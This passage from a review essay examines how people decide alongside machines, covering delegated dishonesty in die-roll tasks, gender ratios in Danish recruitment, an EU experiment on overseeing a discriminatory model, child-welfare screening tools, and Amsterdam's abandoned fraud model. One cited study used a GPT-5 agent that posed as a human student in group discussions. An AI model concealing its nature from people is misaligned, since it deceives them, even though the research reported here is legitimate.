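Conversation with a newer model had less effect on decisions in Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*. In 93 groups of three, 217 students discussed whether a self-driving car should give priority to its passengers, to pedestrians or to neither. The third member of 62 groups was an agent based on GPT-5 that posed as a human and was either supportive or contrarian. Students with the supportive agent gave more reasons and qualifications for their views than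 those in all-human groups, but their final decisions depended mainly on their initial views.

This does not contradict the earlier study, which differed in most respects. Here, the students could argue back and did not know they were talking to a machine. The researchers did not tell anyone in the all-human groups to be supportive or contrarian, so a person in that role might have had the same effect as the agent. Still, the result suggests that an adviser can improve how people reason about a moral choice without changing what they choose.

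### How a pairing changes the person

Testing the person and the machine separately would miss much of this. In the die-roll task, 95% of people reported honestly, and GPT-4 followed honest instructions over 96% of the time. An evaluator who multiplied the two figures would expect about 91% of the pairs to be honest. But only about 75% of people wrote honest rules for a machine, and far fewer set it an honest goal, so well under 91% of the pairs would be honest even if the machine never made a mistake. The calculation wrongly assumes that people ask a machine to do what they would have done themselves. Training in spotting errors might help a judge who has begun to skim her files, but it would not help with a person who wants something different from the decision once a machine is involved.

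To measure how delegation affects honesty, researchers would need to randomly assign people to act for themselves, through a human agent or through a machine, and record any instructions they give and the results. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of delegation, and comparing the last two would show the effect of using a machine instead of a human agent. They could then vary the kind of instructions the machine accepts, since fewer people seem to act dishonestly when it accepts only explicit rules than when it accepts a goal.

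### Small stakes and simple wrongs

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in the advice experiments received a fixed $1.25 for about five minutes, and the friend was imaginary, so choosing for or against him had no consequences for them. The die-roll task has the advantage that people lie for real money. The Max Planck Institute says that behaviour in the task reliably reflects real dishonesty, such as fare dodging. That is useful evidence about people who act for themselves, but it doesn't show that the gap between acting and delegating would be as large if a job or a criminal record were at risk.

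Higher stakes could widen or narrow the gap. A larger reward makes cheating more tempting, and a manager who can blame the software may find delegation even more attractive. But a written instruction to a machine is also evidence against whoever wrote it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses a laboratory die-roll task in which either a person or a machine may check a report and false reports can lead to punishment. Researchers could add the same checks to a delegation experiment to study these effects.

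Online volunteers also have no professional training for the task, and no colleagues or reputation at stake in it. A judge might refuse a dishonest shortcut that a volunteer would take for a few cents, or might be used to shortcuts that would shock a volunteer. Finding out would require an experiment with judges. People who use a machine every day may also become more sceptical of its advice, or more comfortable blaming it.

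Each experiment also covers only one kind of wrong. A false die report takes a little money from a research budget, and favouring a friend is a bias that most people recognise in themselves. Neither resembles carelessly jailing a harmless defendant, or rejecting applicants because of a prejudice the recruiter doesn't know she has. Someone who is honestly mistaken about a group isn't lying, so she has no lie to delegate. Delegation might leave her decisions as unfair as before, or make them fairer if the machine's decisions are less biased than hers.

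## Evidence from recruitment and public services

Experiments with dice and hypothetical friends let researchers control who decides what, but the decisions have few real consequences. Recruiters and public agencies make decisions that affect people's jobs, families and income, and some have introduced machines while keeping records of their staff's decisions. Studies of these records are more realistic than laboratory experiments but harder to interpret, because researchers can rarely choose who uses the machine and usually have to calculate what it would have done alone.

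### Contacting job candidates in Denmark

Jobindex runs Denmark's largest job portal and also finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact 15 to 25 people about a typical vacancy. Since 2023, software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they start searching, and they can consult the list or skip it. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025.

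For each month, the researchers divided women's contact rate by men's, so a ratio below 1 means women were less likely than men to hear about a job. The machine never contacted anyone by itself, so they calculated its ratio from its top candidates, taking as many for each job as the recruiter had contacted.

| Decision-maker | Jobs | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone (simulated) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
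| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – people they contacted from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – people they found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and machines together produce the fairest lists of candidates. There is good evidence that the combination does better than the machine alone, since the difference is large and remains when the comparison covers only the jobs for which recruiters consulted the list. For those jobs, the machine's top candidates have a ratio of 0.710.

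The evidence that recruiters do better with the list than without it is much weaker, partly because the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's text gives a statistically significant difference of 0.063 between the two groups of recruiters, but the ratios in its table, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. A difference of 0.063 is what separates 0.813 from 0.876, the ratio for the later searches, so the significance test may be for that comparison. If the margins printed beside the two ratios are standard errors and the ratios are independent, a difference of 0.041 has a p-value of about 0.06. Kaya and Bogers compared the ratios month by month, which is more sensitive, so a corrected test might still find a significant difference.

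Recruiters also chose when to consult the list, often according to how difficult a job seemed and which industry it was in. This can distort the ratio, which covers everyone with an available CV, including people unqualified for the job. Suppose a database holds 1,000 women, of whom 20 are electricians and 100 are nurses, and 1,000 men, of whom 100 are electricians and 20 are nurses. For every job, with or without the list, recruiters contact a tenth of the people in the right occupation, regardless of gender. They skip the list for six electrician's jobs and four nurse's jobs, and contact 52 women and 68 men, a ratio of 0.76. They consult it for four electrician's jobs and six nurse's jobs, and contact 68 women and 52 men, a ratio of 1.31. The list appears to have helped women only because recruiters consulted it for more of the nurse's jobs and fewer of the electrician's jobs.

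The Danish data show signs of such a difference. The machine's top candidates have a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies about 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The machine made its list before the recruiter decided whether to look, so the recruiter's decision cannot have caused this gap of about 0.03. If the mix of jobs had a similar effect on the recruiters' own choices, it would account for roughly three-quarters of the 0.041. This estimate is rough because the published ratios are monthly averages that do not give each job equal weight.

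Differences in occupation do not explain the whole disparity between men and women. When Kaya and Bogers counted only CVs from the relevant job category, women were still less likely than men to hear from a recruiter in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio of women's chances to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 even for nurses and midwives, most of whom are women. For executives, who are mostly men, it was 1.39. But these figures combine recruiters who consulted the list with those who skipped it, so they cannot show whether the list helped.

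Among people whom recruiters contacted from the list, the ratio was 0.791, lower than among those contacted by recruiters who never looked at it. The joint ratio is higher only because of the searches that followed. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations influenced those searches for the better. A simpler possibility is that the searches look more even because some of the people recruiters would have found anyway were contacted from the list instead. Suppose a recruiter would contact the same 11 men and 9 women with or without the list, and 4 of those men and 2 of those women are on it. If she contacts these six from the list, her search will add 7 men and 7 women and look even, although the list has not changed whom she contacts. A fair test therefore has to compare everyone recruiters contact when they have the list with everyone they would have contacted without it.

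It is also unclear how recruiters would have corrected an imbalance, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results. A recruiter who wanted to contact more women would have to guess candidates' gender from other details in the CV. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from first names, but they found the same trends when they used only people who had stated their gender.

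Equal contact rates also do not show whether recruiters contacted the right people. Jobindex has no data on whom the employers hired, but it does record candidates' responses, and about 15% of candidates replied positively. Jobs with a higher ratio for women had very slightly more positive replies, so there is no sign that contacting more women produced worse matches.

Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. The firm stands to benefit from a finding that its recruiters do best with its software, although the finding that the software alone treats women worst reflects badly on the firm. Jobindex could settle most of these questions by hiding the list for a random selection of jobs.

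### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory machine

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which the researchers decided which participants saw a machine's recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

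The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, an imaginary project tripled it, and they chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version considered age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also considered gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

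Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. Human resources staff hired people for the adding task, and bankers lent money to people in the repayment task. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's recommendations and 477 saw the discriminatory model's. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

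Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans did not. With the discriminatory model, the professionals favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

Women did worse when professionals oversaw the discriminatory model than when professionals decided alone, so the overseers did not keep its bias out of their decisions. But women would probably have done worse still if the model had decided by itself, because the professionals largely ignored it. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

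Overseers who ignore most recommendations reduce the effect of a machine's bias, but they reduce the benefit of its good advice just as much. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. They followed the fair model no more often than the other, whereas overseers who were good at spotting discrimination would have followed it more often.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the kind of candidate they preferred. The preferences participants had stated beforehand did affect their choices, but about equally with either model and with none, so the models apparently did not make people more or less inclined to act on them. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, wrote that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results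 support the first claim, but the second is harder to establish without measuring what each model would have decided alone.

Gillis and colleagues argue that a prediction without group information can leave a person's beliefs about groups untouched. The fair model's results fit this argument for nationality but not for gender. Participants rated nationality as more important than gender when they stated their preferences, so they may have held on to it more firmly.

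The 13 participants who were interviewed tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a machine. Employers could therefore influence such decisions more than the experiment could measure, since nobody in it answered to a manager. The stakes were also low, with human resources staff earning an average of €6.00 from their choices and bankers €4.40. The five-minute task of adding up numbers was also very different from a real job.

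### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, a child-welfare agency has to decide whether to investigate the family. If it wrongly decides not to, the child may come to serious harm, but a needless investigation may frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers make this decision with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates the risk to each child.

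Cheng and colleagues compared these workers with the tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The county then told them that their data had flaws, including errors in the numbers that identify individual children, and sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with the new data. The correction reduced the number of children in the data for the period after the tool's introduction from 51,750 to 35,697.

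| Decision-maker | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap in investigations than the tool would have produced alone. But their investigation rates for Black children and for white children were almost the same as before the tool was introduced. The workers may have corrected the tool's disparity, as the researchers say, or they may have kept making much the same decisions as before. The figures don't show that the tool made workers' decisions fairer, and other things may have changed over the same period.

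The tool alone would have investigated 58% of all children, because the simulation assumes that it would investigate everyone rated high-risk. Workers investigated just under half. A stricter cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but the racial gap would probably still have been larger than the workers'. In the county's data, the top band of high-risk children, labelled "mandatory", includes 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. If the tool had selected only this band, it would have investigated about a quarter of all children, with a gap of 11.7 percentage points. The workers' investigation rate lies between the rates at these two cut-offs, and their gap is smaller than the gap at either.

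A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in danger more often. Proxy bias could make the tool overestimate the danger to Black children if officials have watched their families more closely. Investigation can be a burden or a protection, so a difference in investigation rates does not by itself show which group is worse off.

The researchers also tried to measure accuracy by checking whether the agency later placed the children in foster care. With the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The racial gap in accuracy hardly changed, at 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for the workers.

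Foster care placement is a doubtful standard for judging decisions to investigate, because an investigation can lead to a placement by revealing abuse or prevent one by getting the family help. The workers also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict placements. And when few children go into care, an agency can score well on this measure without investigating anyone. If 10 of 100 reported children would be placed in care, it would be right 90% of the time.

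### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a better test, which measured what happened to the children in a large Colorado county. The county used a tool similar to Allegheny's, built by the same developers. It scores each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal to foster care within two years. The score depends mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new report.

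Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could see the score during the discussion. Children in the trial averaged 2.2 reports, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial included about 170 workers and 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

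The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records. They built an index of harm by averaging six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
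| Drug-related visits per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Index of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The fall in injuries is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none changed significantly at the usual 5% level. The index fell significantly, but only just. The researchers had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst-affected children. Other ways of combining the measures gave similar results. Rates of repeat reports and removals from home did not change significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

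The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, not by investigating more of them. They investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm when the teams could see the score than when they couldn't. Among the children they did investigate, the teams found injuries in about 11% with the score, compared with 6% without it. An evaluator who only counted how often teams followed the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

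Grimon and Mills examined the notes from the meetings to find out how the score helped. Workers mentioned siblings, custody and changes in a family over time more often when they had the score. The researchers suggest that a quick summary of the family's history left more time to consider the new report, which the tool did not take into account. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear". This explanation fits the earlier meta-analysis's finding that pairs do well when the person has an advantage over the machine, but it is tentative because the notes varied a lot in quality.

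The score's effects on racial differences are striking but are based on data from only 170 Black children. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely than similar children to face an investigation. With the score, the difference almost disappeared. The smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also fell by at least half, but these reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the researchers used their statistics software.

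Grimon and Mills also cite an evaluation commissioned by Allegheny County (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) as finding smaller racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. That evaluation compared periods before and after the introduction, so it is weaker evidence that the tool caused the reduction than a randomised trial would be.

The trial directly compares workers alone with workers who have the tool's score, so this part of the claim of complementarity is experimental. The law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to simulate the comparison with the tool. They conclude that workers with the score would probably do better than the tool alone on both harm and fairness. The simulation is harder than it would be for bail, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened to a child if the agency had made the opposite decision about whether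 to investigate. An investigation can itself protect a child, so they cannot simply use the recorded outcome.

One of the tool's developers also leads the research programme that includes the trial. However, the main outcomes came from hospitals, so neither the agency nor the developers could easily influence them. Of the studies of real decisions described here, this trial provides the strongest evidence that a machine can help people do less harm.

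### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications that might need further investigation, but abandoned it. According to the City of Amsterdam, the model, called Smart Check, learned from past applications and used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected.

Amsterdam took more care than others had. Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model selected vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. When a journalist asked Amsterdam for its code and documents, the city handed over everything at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this openness to the city's confidence that it had designed a fair system.

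After tests showed bias in an early version of the model, the city revised it and tried the new version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. According to a Pulitzer Center account of the pilot, the system was still neither fair nor effective. A model that passes a fairness test on old applications can therefore fail on new ones, perhaps because different people apply or because the corrections fitted the old data too closely.

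The city had intended the pilot to show whether the new way of working was better for its citizens, so the model's bias should be compared with that of the existing process. Suppose caseworkers investigate 12% of honest women and 10% of honest men, while a model would investigate 8% and 5%. The model treats women and men more unequally, with a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.2, but it investigates fewer honest people of both sexes. A city would reject the model if it required equal treatment, but keep it if it wanted to minimise harm. Amsterdam's choice was easier because its model was also ineffective, so there was little benefit to weigh against the bias.

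### The studies side by side

In the table, "observed" means the decision-maker made the decisions, and "simulated" means researchers calculated what it would have decided. The last row adds the Dane County bail trial for comparison.

| Study | Observed | Simulated | Standard | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Bogers, Danish recruitment | Recruiters alone and with the machine, on different jobs | Machine alone | Equal chance of contact for women and men | Women's contact rate divided by men's | Machine 0.699, recruiters 0.813, together 0.854; the last difference may come from the mix of jobs |
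| Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending experiment | Professionals alone, with a fair model and with a discriminatory one | None | No preference by gender or nationality | Effect of each characteristic on choices | Oversight did not keep out the discriminatory model's bias; the fair model reduced gender bias only |
| Stapleton and colleagues, Allegheny County | Workers before and with the tool | Tool alone | Equal investigation rates; later foster care | Gap between Black and white children; share of correct decisions | Gaps of 7.8 points before the tool, 7.1 with it and 17.9 for the tool alone; accuracy unclear |
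| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Teams with and without the score, at random | Tool alone | Less harm to children | Hospital visits | Less harm with the score; 21% fewer injury admissions, but uncertain |
| Amsterdam pilot | Model's selections among real applications | None | Fair and effective selection | Bias between groups | Bias remained, including against women; the city abandoned the model |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County | Judge with and without the score, at random | Score alone | Later offences and missed hearings | False positives, false negatives and weighted error | No significant effect on the judge's errors; more false positives for the score alone |
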